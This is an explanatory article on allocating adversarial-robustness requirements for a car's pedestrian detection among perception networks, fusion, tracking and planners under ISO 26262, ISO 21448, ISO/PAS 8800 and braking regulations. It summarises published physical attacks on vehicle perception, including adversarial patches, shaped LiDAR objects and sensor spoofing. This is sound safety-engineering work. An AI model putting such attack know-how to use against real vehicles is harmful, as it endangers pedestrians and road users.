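# Dividing adversarial robustness between a vehicle's perception networks and its other safeguards

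## The braking decision and the attacks on it

To decide when to brake, an automated vehicle measures its surroundings with sensors, uses neural networks to pick out people and vehicles in those measurements, and uses other software to work out where each is heading and whether the car must slow down. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which such a system keeps working properly when somebody deliberately manipulates what its sensors measure. Researchers have studied it mostly as a property of the networks. But a vehicle maker is responsible for the whole car, which also has several kinds of sensor, a running record of what was there a moment ago, maps, perhaps radio messages from other vehicles, and planning software that can slow the car down.

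Engineers can therefore divide a vehicle-level goal among several safeguards. A *safeguard* is any part of the vehicle they credit with preventing a hazard, whether a network, sensor channel, check or planning rule. An *allocation* assigns shares of the goal to particular safeguards.

Suppose a car with a camera, a radar and a LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distances) is driving at 50 km/h on an urban road when a pedestrian starts to cross ahead. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives a braking distance of around 15 m from 30 mph, about 48 km/h. If computation and brake engagement take half a second, the car, moving at 13.9 m per second, travels another 7 m before it starts to slow. The decision to brake must therefore come while the pedestrian is still about 22 m away.

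### From the sensors to the brakes

The camera produces a detailed but flat image, so software has to infer distance from it. The LiDAR sends out infrared pulses and produces a point cloud, a set of points in three dimensions, some of which lie on the pedestrian. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey ("systematisation of knowledge") of attacks on vehicle perception, explains that the radar measures range and speed and copes with fog and rain, but resolves shapes poorly.

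Detection networks turn these measurements into lists of objects. For each candidate object, a camera detector outputs a bounding box, a label and a confidence between 0 and 1, such as "person, 0.84, in this rectangle". It then discards candidates whose confidence falls below a threshold, which most systems set at around 0.5, according to *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

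Fusion then combines information from the sensors. In Autoware, an open-source driving system, an object merger combines the results of the various detectors, so a person detected by both the camera and the LiDAR becomes one entry. Other designs combine the data before detection. Tracking links the entries from frame to frame to produce a *track* for each object, which gives it an identity and a running estimate of its position and velocity. Tracks also feed back into detection. If the detector suddenly stops reporting an object, Autoware's interpolator uses the track to keep that object on the list.

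Prediction adds the paths the pedestrian may take next, with a probability for each, so the planner receives objects with a class, a shape and predicted paths. It also receives data that Autoware's documentation describes as "more primitive than detected objects", namely the bare locations of obstacles and a map of the areas the sensors cannot see into. A person whom every detector has missed may still appear in this data as an unlabelled cluster of points. The planner computes a trajectory from all this, and a control module turns it into throttle and brake commands, as in Baidu's Apollo, another open driving platform.

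Some vehicles don't keep these stages separate. Autoware offers a learned planner that reads the tracked objects and proposes trajectories, and its developers describe learned perception as the next step. The less separate the stages are, the harder it is to credit one with catching another's mistakes.

### Missed detection and false braking

A *missed detection* occurs when a real object is absent from the planner's input. *False braking*, or phantom braking, is braking for an object that is not there or poses no threat. False braking is less obviously dangerous, but a car that stops suddenly in traffic can be hit from behind.

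A change that reduces one of these errors often increases the other, because many of the settings in the chain only determine how much evidence is enough. Suppose the camera network gives a half-hidden pedestrian a confidence of 0.45 and a life-sized figure on a poster 0.42. A threshold of 0.5 discards both detections, while a threshold of 0.4 keeps both, and the car may brake for the poster. The same trade-off arises if the tracker waits for five consistent frames before it confirms an object. This removes flickering errors, but at ten frames a second the car travels 7 m in the meantime. A better sensor or network can reduce both errors at once, which adjusting a threshold cannot do.

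The best-known case of this trade going wrong involved no attacker. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the street. The car's radar and LiDAR had registered her about six seconds before the impact, Fortune (2018) reported from the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. At 43 mph, a car covers more than 100 m in that time. But the software kept changing its label for her. Whenever the label was "vehicle" or "bicycle", it treated her as travelling in the same direction as the car, in the neighbouring lane, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. The error therefore arose in classification and prediction rather than detection.

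At 1.3 seconds before impact, with about 25 m left, the system determined that it needed to brake hard, but Uber had disabled emergency braking under computer control. It had done so "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", according to the NTSB account quoted in The Truth About Cars' *NTSB Releases Preliminary Report on Fatal Uber Crash* (2018). As a safeguard, Uber relied instead on the human operator to step in, but it had not designed the system to alert her.

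### The means of attack

An *adversarial example* is an input altered so that a neural network gets it wrong, although a person would notice little wrong with it. In early attacks, the attacker edited the pixel values of a stored image. Attacking a moving car is harder because the alteration has to work in the physical world. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Seeing isn't Believing* that distance, viewing angle, light and background keep changing as the car approaches, so an attack that fools the network in only one or two frames of video achieves little, and it has to work in most of them.

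Printed patches, the most common physical form of attack, are patterns on a sticker, sign or piece of clothing that push the detector's confidence below its threshold. Zhao and colleagues, who had full access to the networks they attacked, reported success rates of up to 92.4% at distances from 1 m to 25 m. Their main target was a stop sign. The evidence for pedestrians is weaker. Yan and colleagues had volunteers wear a 24 cm square patch and found high success rates at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m from the camera. At 22 m the same patch is about fifteen times narrower in the image than at 1.5 m, so the physical test is very weak evidence about a car that still has room to stop. Their digital results matter more for an assessor, because patches computed on one detector also badly degraded others with a different architecture.

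Attackers can use shaped objects to fool a LiDAR, much as they use patches to fool a camera. A LiDAR measures geometry and is largely unaffected by printed colour, so the attacker designs the shape of a solid object. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2022) cites one such object that, placed on top of a vehicle, hid the vehicle from LiDAR detectors in 80% of cases. *Exorcising "Wraith"* (2023) describes printed objects that fooled camera and LiDAR detectors at the same time, so Apollo's fused detection missed them.

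In *sensor spoofing*, the attacker interferes with the signal rather than changing the scene. False laser pulses can add points to a LiDAR scan or mask real ones, radio transmissions can create or suppress radar objects, and forged satellite signals can shift the car's estimate of its own position. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) surveys 121 papers and follows each attack from the sensor to the wheels. It lists the practical limits. LiDAR spoofers can inject only a limited number of points, within a narrow angle, and newer LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses to expose forgeries. Faking an object closer than 5 m to a modern sensor remains difficult.

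Each of these methods can be used for either of two goals. A *hiding attack* causes a missed detection of a real object, and an *appearing attack* makes the system report an object that does not exist. A successful appearing attack makes the car in the example brake falsely. *Exorcising "Wraith"* treats attacks that change an object's label as a combination of the two. For example, if the system reports a pedestrian as a parked motorcycle, the pedestrian has been hidden and a motorcycle has appeared.

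A "successful" attack may fool the perception network without changing what the car does. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) dressed simulated pedestrians in a flower pattern that a detector tends to classify as a stop sign. One pedestrian wearing the pattern biased the perception network but never stopped the car in ten runs. Two pedestrians standing still, each wearing half of a larger pattern, also failed to stop it. When the two walked alongside the car and stayed in view, it came to a full stop in up to 50% of runs.

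### Why an attack is not a random fault

A corroded connector can make a camera fail regardless of who is crossing the road, whereas an attacker chooses a failure that causes harm. The attacker can also repeat it, since an adversarial patch that works against one car will probably work against every car with the same network. An attacker can also wait for moments when the car is vulnerable, which might look negligible when averaged over a year of driving. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack on satellite positioning that strikes only when the satellite signal outweighs the more reliable sources in the car's position estimate.

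The chance that a patch hides a pedestrian long enough to prevent braking depends on whether the network's errors are independent from frame to frame. Suppose a patch makes the camera network miss the pedestrian in 60% of frames. Between 45 m and 22 m the car has about 1.7 seconds, or 16 frames at ten a second. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in all 16 frames would be $0.6^{16}$, about 1 in 3,500. But the same patch faces the same network in every frame, in nearly the same light and at nearly the same angle. If the misses are correlated, the chance can be as high as 60%. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents a patch, aimed at pedestrian detectors on roadside cameras, that is optimized to cause long unbroken runs of missed frames.

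Wang and colleagues printed stop signs with five published attacks designed to hide them from detectors, filmed the signs along a real road from 45 m down to 4 m, and used the measured detection rates in a simulation of a car with tracking, planning and control. The strongest attack had a 71.2% success rate against its detector. The simulated car still never ran the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph, because the tracker always picked up the sign while the car could still stop in time.

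This result is less reassuring for two reasons. First, the 71.2% attack success rate is an average over nine distance ranges, and the old detector could not find even an untouched sign beyond 20 m. Averaged the same way, its miss rate for the untouched sign is 66%, so most of the reported success came from the detector's short range, and the tracker was barely tested against the attack itself. Second, the simulation dropped detections at random, using the measured probability for each range, which again assumes that misses are independent from frame to frame.

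Then the same researchers redesigned the attacks to account for the car's braking distance and the rest of its software, and the violation rate rose by around 70% (presumably percentage points, since it started at zero). In redesigning the attacks, they acted as *adaptive attackers*, who know the safeguards and design their attacks against them. Such attackers vary in how much they know. White-box attackers know the network's full internals, black-box attackers see only its inputs and outputs, and grey-box attackers fall in between.

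No car withstands every conceivable attacker, so a claim of robustness needs an *attack set*, a list of the attacks against which the claim holds, with limits on the attacker's means. For the car in the example, it might include printed patterns up to a stated size on clothing or street furniture, solid objects up to a stated size at the roadside, and one laser or radio transmitter beyond a stated distance, all used by someone who has studied an identical car. It might exclude malicious software inside the vehicle, which other protections must deal with. The limits are a judgement, and an assessor can challenge them only if they are stated.

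### The allocation question

If a pattern in the attack set can fool the camera network, the makers must rely on the car's other safeguards. The LiDAR and radar may still detect the pedestrian, unless the same object defeats them too. The tracker may keep track of the pedestrian through a gap in detection if it had a track before the gap began. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found similar behavior in commercial cars, which keep a detected traffic sign in memory until they have passed it, so a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the system might detect the sign. A map can show the crossing but not the person on it. An oncoming car may have a clear view of the pedestrian and a radio to send a warning. The planner may already have slowed the car. Safety standards have rules for splitting a requirement between sufficiently independent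 components, but an adaptive attacker looks for places where the components are not independent enough.

Published research mostly covers attacks on one type of sensor at a time. Khan and colleagues catalogue 48 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on vehicle perception from 2019 to 2025. Seventeen concern cameras alone, 17 LiDAR alone and seven radar alone. Only seven concern systems that fuse several sensors, and three of those manipulate just one sensor. The other four study a *joint attack*, one designed to defeat several safeguards at once. Only 15 of the 48 studies include real-world tests. Zhang and colleagues, who counted differently, found that researchers had evaluated only four of 59 attacks on detection or localisation under sensor fusion.

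Having only four studies of joint attacks does not show that such attacks are rarely feasible. Khan and colleagues attribute the shortage to expensive equipment, simulators that cannot model the physics across sensors, and research groups that know lasers or machine learning but seldom both. They also note that papers that break one sensor often recommend fusion as the remedy without testing whether it would have stopped the attack. For most attacks in the literature, no published experiment has tested an engineer's assumption that the LiDAR will catch what the camera misses.

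## Writing the two vehicle-level goals and dividing the risk

Before an engineer can give the LiDAR or the tracker a share of the pedestrian goal, the goal must state in numbers how far away the car must detect the pedestrian, how quickly, and how often it may fail. Czarnecki and Salay (2019) argue in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* that a perception requirement should state a detection range for each scenario, with bounds on uncertainty and timing, and that engineers should derive all of these from the risk of a crash.

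They also ask for a definition of the thing to detect, which is harder to write than it looks. Their example counts people as pedestrians only if they are in the road and are not riding anything or sitting in a vehicle. That covers Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle. It leaves out somebody on the kerb who is about to step off, even though the car in the example needs to detect that person too.

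### What the braking rules require

Regulators have already written limited versions of both goals. In May 2024 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which covers automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires the system to brake for pedestrians at any speed above 10 km/h and below 73 km/h. In the track tests, the car must not touch the pedestrian mannequin.

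4activeSystems' *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* lists two tests for false braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that road crews lay over trenches, which is harmless but reflects radar strongly. In the other, it passes between two stationary vehicles outside its path. The car fails if its automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more (about 2.5 m/s²) to the deceleration from the driver's own braking. A car that slows at 0.2 g for the plate therefore passes, although at that rate it would stop from 50 km/h in about seven seconds.

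The test conditions are easy for the sensors. The road is dry and nearly level, the sensors are clean, and there is no rain or fog. Pedestrian tests in the dark take place at 0.2 lux or less and daylight tests at 2,000 lux or more, so neither covers a lamplit urban street at night. The car never passes under a bridge or an overhead sign during a test, yet truckers have complained that the shadow of an overpass can trigger false braking, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*. The tests also include no attempts to fool the car. A pass is therefore evidence of ordinary competence, which an assessor should want to see before discussing attacks.

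The standard's compliance date is uncertain. Large manufacturers have until 1 September 2029, but on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed extending the deadline to 1 September 2031. It cited preliminary tests in which model year 2025 cars struggled at high speed and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). The 2029 date stands unless the agency adopts an amendment, as Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) explain in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, although some trade outlets reported the extension as settled. A lawsuit by the carmakers' association is also pending. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters report in French, quotes the association's president as warning that the standard in its present form would make cars behave erratically. He expects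 the usual trade-off between the two errors, with fewer collisions but more false braking.

UN Regulation 152, which the European Union and others apply, is less strict about contact and allows the car to hit the target at up to a set maximum speed. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* records an amendment, phased in from May 2024, that lowered the maximum for pedestrians to the one already in force for cars. The regulation also has an appendix on robustness against "false reaction", revised in 2021, and rules on how many runs a test needs and how to treat failed runs. The text the EU published, UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 152 de las Naciones Unidas* (2024), includes amendments in force since September 2023.

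Track tests like these can't establish a small failure rate. If a car passes ten runs out of ten, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. But a maker can borrow the rules' definitions (no contact, less than 0.25 g of unwanted braking) and attach its own probabilities to them.

### The detection window

The earlier estimate that the car needs about 22 m to stop used a rounded braking distance. For a speed $v$, a delay $t$ before the brakes engage and a deceleration $a$, the distance is

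$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a 0.5 s delay and braking at 7 m/s², the car travels 6.9 m before it starts braking and another 13.8 m before it stops, so it must detect the pedestrian from at least 20.7 m away.

Suppose the pedestrian comes into clear view at 40 m. The car then has 19.3 m, or about 1.4 seconds, to detect them. In this *detection window*, a camera running at 30 frames a second takes about 42 frames. A hiding attack that lasts through the window succeeds even if the network detects the pedestrian afterwards.

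The window shrinks quickly when conditions get worse. On a wet road that allows braking at only 4 m/s², the car needs 31 m to stop, which leaves 0.6 seconds, or 19 frames. If the pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van at 25 m on a dry road, the window is 0.3 seconds, or 9 frames. A tracker that takes half a second to confirm an object will confirm the pedestrian too late.

Even a short delay in braking also leads to a surprisingly fast impact. If the car starts braking $s$ metres late, it still needs $s$ metres to stop when it reaches the pedestrian, so it hits them at $\sqrt{2as}$. For a delay of 5 m, which is only 11 frames, the impact speed is 30 km/h.

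With these figures, the two goals for the car in the example might read as follows.

- On a dry urban road at up to 50 km/h, when a pedestrian in the car's path or about to enter it has been in view since 40 m, the planner receives that pedestrian's position before the gap falls to 20.7 m. Failures to do so cause a collision at most $10^{-8}$ times per hour of driving.
- The car brakes by 0.25 g or more for an object that is not there or poses no threat at most $10^{-5}$ times per hour of driving.

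The rates are illustrative. The limit for false braking is a thousand times looser than the limit for missed-detection collisions, on the assumption that one false stop in a thousand ends in a comparably bad crash. In a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive 400 hours a year, the limits would permit about one missed-detection collision every two and a half years and 400 false stops a year.

### From crashes per hour to missed frames

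A figure of $10^{-8}$ per hour is of little use to a team training a detection network, because the team measures the share of images in which the network misses something. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) set out to connect the two measures within the safety case, a maker's structured argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe. They found that one earlier template had a sample claim about crashes per million miles at the top and another about a detector recognising traffic lights in 87% of images at the bottom, with no argument connecting them. Their Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP) connects such claims through a chain of inequalities.

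The chain begins with the probability of a crash caused by one perception component's mistakes, assuming everything else in the car works as designed. Analysts then list *hazardous misperception patterns*. Each pattern combines a driving scenario in which a wrong move leads to a crash with the sequences of perception errors that would cause that move. In the running example, the scenario is a pedestrian crossing ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the errors are misses that last until the gap is below 20.7 m. The pattern excludes harmless errors, such as missing the pedestrian at 80 m but detecting them at 60 m.

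Where two patterns overlap, the analysts give the overlap a pattern of its own. No crash then counts twice, and the limits add up:

$$R \ge R_{\text{res}} + \sum_i R_i$$

Here $R$ is the total risk the component may contribute, $R_i$ is the limit for pattern $i$, and $R_{\text{res}}$ covers crashes that fit no pattern on the list. Salay and colleagues describe the total as a risk budget, since a maker can tighten one limit to relax another.

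For the residual, they suggest using a catalogue of pre-crash scenarios from US data that accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which would leave 0.6%. They acknowledge that this assumes human crashes are a guide to automated ones. The assumption fails for attacks, because a printed pattern that hides a pedestrian from a network does not hide them from a driver, so decades of crash reports don't include such cases. More testing doesn't eliminate the residual either. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* that there will always be some situations a car can meet on the road that its makers never tested.

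Each pattern's limit then splits into a product:

$$R_i \ge c_i \, m_i \, e_i$$

The *exposure* $e_i$ is how often the scenario occurs. The *misperception rate* $m_i$ is the probability that the dangerous sequence of errors happens in such a scenario, and the *crash rate* $c_i$ is the probability that a crash follows those errors. Analysts can avoid running simulations by pessimistically setting $c_i$ to 1. They also have to show that the pattern is complete, meaning that no perception error outside it could cause a crash in that scenario.

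Of the three factors, only the misperception rate depends much on the network, and it varies with conditions such as rain, glare, crowding or the colour of an object. Salay and colleagues call these perception-only conditions, because they affect what the car perceives without changing how it moves. The overall rate is an average over them:

$$m_i = \sum_j m_{ij}\, w_{ij}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the share of encounters in which condition $j$ holds and $m_{ij}$ is the misperception rate under it.

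Finally, because a network processes one frame at a time, the analysts need a formula for calculating the chance of the whole dangerous sequence from the chance of missing the object in a single frame.

### The stopped-car example

Salay and colleagues analyze one pattern, in which a car approaches a stationary car at up to 40 km/h, using a LiDAR detector called PointPillars that runs at ten frames a second. They find through physics and simulation that the shortest dangerous interruption in braking lasts 0.48 s, or five frames. The tracker drops an object only after nine consecutive misses, so a dangerous interruption requires the detector to miss the stationary car at least 14 times during an approach of up to 55 frames.

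The measured miss rate was 5.2% per frame in ordinary scenes and 4.5% in crowded ones. Adding a margin for sampling error at 99% confidence raises these rates to 6.7% and 11.0%. If misses are independent from frame to frame, the chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames is at most 1 in 87,000 in ordinary scenes and 1 in 490 in crowded ones. Weighted by how common each kind of scene is, these bounds average about $10^{-4}$ per approach.

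About nine tenths of that figure comes from crowded scenes, even though the detector did slightly better in them. The researchers had only 67 crowded frames, compared with 1,479 ordinary ones, so the margin of error for crowded scenes is much wider. The cheapest way to improve the safety case here would be to collect more crowded frames, without changing the network.

Their final bound, $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$, is a probability per snapshot. The system takes ten snapshots a second, so the bound comes to about 0.008 per hour, or one crash in roughly 126 hours. This hourly figure is a deliberately pessimistic limit for a research detector with no second sensor, not a forecast, but it is nearly a million times higher than $10^{-8}$.

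Without the tracker, five misses would be enough for the dangerous sequence, and by the same counting its chance in ordinary scenes would rise from 1 in 87,000 to about 3 in 10. Nearly all the calculated safety comes from the tracker's memory combined with the assumption that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues concede that this assumption fails for unusual-looking cars, where one miss probably means the detector will miss every time. If every miss persisted like this, the chance of the dangerous sequence would be the single-frame miss rate, 6.7%. The assumption may also fail for an object with an adversarial patch, because the patch deliberately makes the object unusual.

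### A budget for the pedestrian

Now take the pedestrian goal of $10^{-8}$ per hour. Suppose that once in 100 hours of driving a pedestrian crosses in such a way that the car must brake hard or hit them, so the exposure is $10^{-2}$ per hour, and set the crash rate to 1. Then

$$m \le \frac{10^{-8}}{10^{-2} \times 1} = 10^{-6}$$

and the car may miss the pedestrian through the whole window in at most one encounter in a million.

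No maker will demonstrate a failure rate of $10^{-6}$ per encounter by driving. Supporting that rate at 95% confidence takes about three million independent encounters without a failure, or 300 million hours on the road at one encounter per 100 hours. This makes it attractive to split the figure among several safeguards, each with a share modest enough to test. If a camera and a LiDAR each miss one pedestrian in a thousand, both will miss the same pedestrian one time in a million, but only if their misses are independent.

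A patch on a pedestrian's coat appears to fit into this scheme as one more perception-only condition. It alters how the pedestrian looks to the network and leaves the car's dynamics alone. Czarnecki and Salay even list variations in clothing among the features that a specification should cover. So let $q$ be the share of encounters in which somebody is using the attack:

$$m = (1-q)\,m_{\text{ordinary}} + q\,m_{\text{attack}}$$

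If the attack succeeds half the time, $m_{\text{attack}}$ is 0.5. Even if the car never missed a pedestrian in ordinary conditions, the budget would hold only if $0.5\,q \le 10^{-6}$, that is, if attacks occurred in no more than two encounters in a million. The fleet of 100,000 cars has about 400,000 such encounters a year, so the budget allows 0.8 attacked encounters annually. One person who wore the coat to work for a week could use up several years' allowance.

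For rain, the share $w$ depends on the climate. Salay and colleagues suggest taking such figures from weather bureaus, and figures on vehicle colours and shapes from sales statistics. No office keeps equivalent records for adversarial coats, and past records would be a poor guide anyway, because the frequency could jump within a week of someone publishing a working pattern.

An attacker also invalidates a simplification that makes ISCaP practical. Salay and colleagues observe that replacing the detector should not normally change how often a scenario or condition occurs, so a maker can retrain the network without redoing the rest of the safety case. But attackers choose their patterns to suit the network. If a new version is vulnerable to a pattern that anyone can print at home, its release may itself raise $q$. An attacker who steps into the road, or pushes a dummy into it, also raises the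 exposure $e$. The attacker then partly controls two of the factors in the product.

### Requirements that hold given an attack

The way out is to stop multiplying by $q$. A maker can state the requirement *conditionally*: given that the attack is happening, the failure probability stays below a limit. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the attack set, the missed-detection requirement becomes

$$P(\text{missed detection} \mid \text{encounter},\, a) \le L \quad \text{for every } a \in \mathcal{A}$$

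where "missed detection" means a miss that lasts through the detection window. The false-braking requirement has the same form, with appearing attacks in place of hiding attacks and unwanted braking of 0.25 g or more as the failure. The ordinary budget of $10^{-6}$ remains alongside both of them for encounters in which nobody is attacking.

The words "for every" matter because an adaptive attacker will use whichever attack works. If nine of ten tested attacks never work and one always does, the average success rate is 10%, which may look tolerable in a report, but the car will fail every time against this attacker.

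Conditional limits can also be tested. Supporting a limit of one in a thousand at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure for each attack. That many runs are hard to do on a test track but practical in a simulator, provided the simulator reproduces the attack faithfully and varies the scene from run to run.

One can object that this only hides the frequency. Why should $L$ be one in a thousand, and not one in ten? Any answer depends on a view of how often attacks happen, and so does the attack set itself, since a maker who leaves out lorry-sized decoys has presumably judged them rare. The objection is correct, and the arithmetic makes the hidden assumption easy to read off. If the whole budget of $10^{-6}$ goes to attacks, each limit implies a highest tolerable frequency:

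| Failure probability given an attack | Highest tolerable share of encounters with an attack | Attacked encounters per year in the example fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 in 1,000,000 | 0.8 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 4 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 40 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 400 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | every encounter | 400,000 |

In the product, a low guess for $q$ makes a weak safeguard look adequate, and no test can expose the mistake. With a conditional limit, engineers can test the safeguard whatever $q$ turns out to be, and the maker can declare the value of $q$ it assumes and watch for signs that this value is wrong. Marko and colleagues want vehicles to monitor and report on their own safety and security in service, which would help. Monitoring would work better for appearing attacks than for hiding attacks, because a car that brakes for nothing leaves a record of braking,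 while a car that fails to detect a pedestrian but happens not to hit them may record nothing unusual.

Protection against attacks often makes ordinary driving worse. Deciding whether to accept that trade is the one choice for which a maker has to guess how common attacks will be. Suppose a lower detection threshold cuts the success of the worst patch from 50% to 5% but adds $10^{-5}$ false stops per hour. If one false stop in a thousand ends in a comparably bad crash, the change causes $10^{-8}$ crashes per hour, whether or not there are attacks. It prevents $0.45 \times 10^{-2} \times q$ crashes per hour. The two are equal when $q$ is about 2.2 in a million, which in the example fleet is roughly one attacked encounter a year. The maker has to judge whether attacks will be more or less frequent than that, but it doesn't need a precise estimate of $q$.

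## Splitting a requirement under the safety standards

Carmakers were dividing requirements between redundant parts long before they used neural networks. Part 9 of ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, describes the procedure, which is called ASIL decomposition. It would let the makers of the example car divide the pedestrian goal between a camera channel and a LiDAR channel, provided they can show the two are sufficiently independent. A channel here means a sensor together with the software that detects objects from its measurements.

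### The permitted splits

An Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) grades how rigorously engineers must develop and check whatever meets a requirement. The grades run from A to D, with QM (quality management) below them for requirements that need only ordinary quality control. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table that determines the grade. Analysts rate the severity of the harm from S1 to S3, the exposure to the situation from E1 to E4, and the controllability from C1 to C3, where C3 means that people can hardly prevent the harm. The sum of the three numbers in effect sets the grade, with 10 giving D, 9 giving C, 8 giving B, 7 giving A, and anything lower giving QM.

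Hitting a pedestrian at 50 km/h is rated S3 because survival is uncertain. Pedestrians often cross urban roads (E4), and with no driver watching, nobody is likely to prevent the collision (C3). The missed-detection goal is therefore ASIL D. False braking is rated nearly as high, since Abbaspour and colleagues list some types of unintended braking under ASIL C and some types of unwanted deceleration under ASIL D.

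ISO 26262 permits three ways to split an ASIL D requirement between two elements. The letter in brackets records the original grade.

- C(D) and A(D)
- B(D) and B(D)
- D(D) and QM(D)

Engineers can split again, so one B may become two As, and the car's three sensor channels could carry B, A and A.

The D and QM split is attractive for neural networks because the maker doesn't have to show that it developed the network to ASIL D. A conventional monitor takes the whole ASIL D requirement and the network needs only QM, so the monitor must find the pedestrian without the network's help. Abbaspour and colleagues warn that engineers wrongly treat QM parts as harmless. In their example, a QM-graded module determines whether a car is on a road where the driver may take their hands off the wheel. If it mistakes a nearby road for the motorway, the car may leave its lane and hit something.

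Two B grades can add up to a D, but the grades are not probabilities. A lower grade relaxes the requirements on the methods engineers use for each element. ISO 26262's target for random hardware failures, below $10^{-8}$ per hour for ASIL D, still applies to the goal as a whole. The limit chosen earlier for pedestrian collisions is the same number, but the standard's target doesn't cover a network that fails to detect a pedestrian in a patterned coat while its hardware is working.

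All three splits require independence. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sari and Reuss, 2019) explains that each of the two new requirements must achieve the safety goal by itself, and that the elements that implement them must be sufficiently independent. If the maker can't show this, both requirements keep the original grade, and the maker must develop two ASIL D channels.

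Requiring each half to suffice alone causes trouble when there are two goals, here avoiding both missed pedestrians and false braking. If the car brakes whenever either channel reports a pedestrian, it misses one only when both channels fail, but a false report from either causes false braking. If it brakes only when both channels agree, false braking requires a false report from both, but a miss by either is enough to miss the pedestrian. A two-out-of-three vote among the camera, LiDAR and radar gives some protection against both errors. If each channel independently misses one pedestrian in a thousand, at least two will miss the same pedestrian about three times in a million, which is three times the budget of $10^{-6}$.

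### Looking for dependent failures

Engineers support the claim of independence with a *dependent failure analysis*. They look for cascading failures, in which a fault in one element makes another fail, and for common causes, in which a single event or property makes several elements fail together. Part 9 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* has a clause on this analysis and an annex with a framework for it. For each way two elements can be coupled, the engineers either show that the coupling is absent or add a measure against it. For the car's camera and LiDAR channels, the result might look like this:

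| Coupling | How both channels could fail | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | Both run on one processor, which overheats | Separate boards and power supplies |
| Shared input | Both use one clock, which drifts | A second clock to check against |
| Communication | LiDAR data floods a shared network and delays the camera's detections | Reserved bandwidth for each channel |
| Unintended interface | A short circuit in the LiDAR damages a camera cable beside it | Separate wiring routes |
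| Environment | Fog scatters the laser pulses and hides the pedestrian from the camera | Radar, or a lower speed in fog |
| Identical parts | Both use the same software library, with the same bug | Different suppliers |
| Shared development | One set of labelling rules leaves out wheelchair users | Separate specifications and labelling teams |

Engineers routinely use separate boards and cables, and an assessor can check them by inspection. Shared development is harder to rule out for neural networks. For example, if annotators use the camera images to label the LiDAR's point clouds, anybody they overlook in the images will be missing from both sets of training labels, and a wiring diagram would not show the omission.

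ISO 26262 also limits what the analysis covers, because it addresses hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software but excludes their nominal performance. Fog or unusual clothing can make a detector fail even when nothing has malfunctioned. Sari and Reuss therefore propose ways to extend dependent failure analysis to technological shortcomings, which fall under a different standard.

### Measures inside and outside the network

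ISO 21448, on the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation, and hazards from foreseeable misuse. Engineers can address these hazards inside the AI component, by improving the detector, or outside it, by adding a different sensor or restricting where and how fast the car drives.

Abbaspour and colleagues combine measures inside and outside the module that checks whether the car is on a permitted road. Inside the module, accuracy must fall by less than 1% when the satellite position is off by 5 m. Outside it, the car uses satellite positioning, camera and radar together. If any of them stops sending valid data for more than 200 milliseconds, the car relies less on that source, and if the combined confidence stays below 0.75 for over 100 milliseconds, the car slows down and alerts the driver.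 Because these triggers respond to missing data and low confidence, they would not detect an error that all the sensors report confidently.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, adds rules for the AI component. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies them to a camera network that detects traffic signs. Engineers allocate safety requirements to the AI component and choose measures to meet them, in the architecture or the development process. They must also show that the combination is effective. If the component does not meet a requirement, or meets it for only some of its possible inputs, they must report this to the team responsible for the surrounding system so that the team can add a safeguard there.

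This reporting duty is the part of the standards most useful for allocation. If the camera team finds a pattern that hides pedestrians, the pattern becomes a known insufficiency, and the vehicle team must decide which other safeguard will cover it. But someone has to look for the pattern first, and the robustness conditions in Hawkins's example are limited to rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign, with no attacks among them.

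Redundancy also counts as an AI measure under ISO/PAS 8800. The standard's August 2024 draft puts architectural redundancy in the same annex as robust training methods. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a related technical report on AI and functional safety, separates the two more clearly. In Standards Australia's published contents list, supervision and redundancy come under the architecture around the AI, and a separate clause covers making the AI component itself more reliable.

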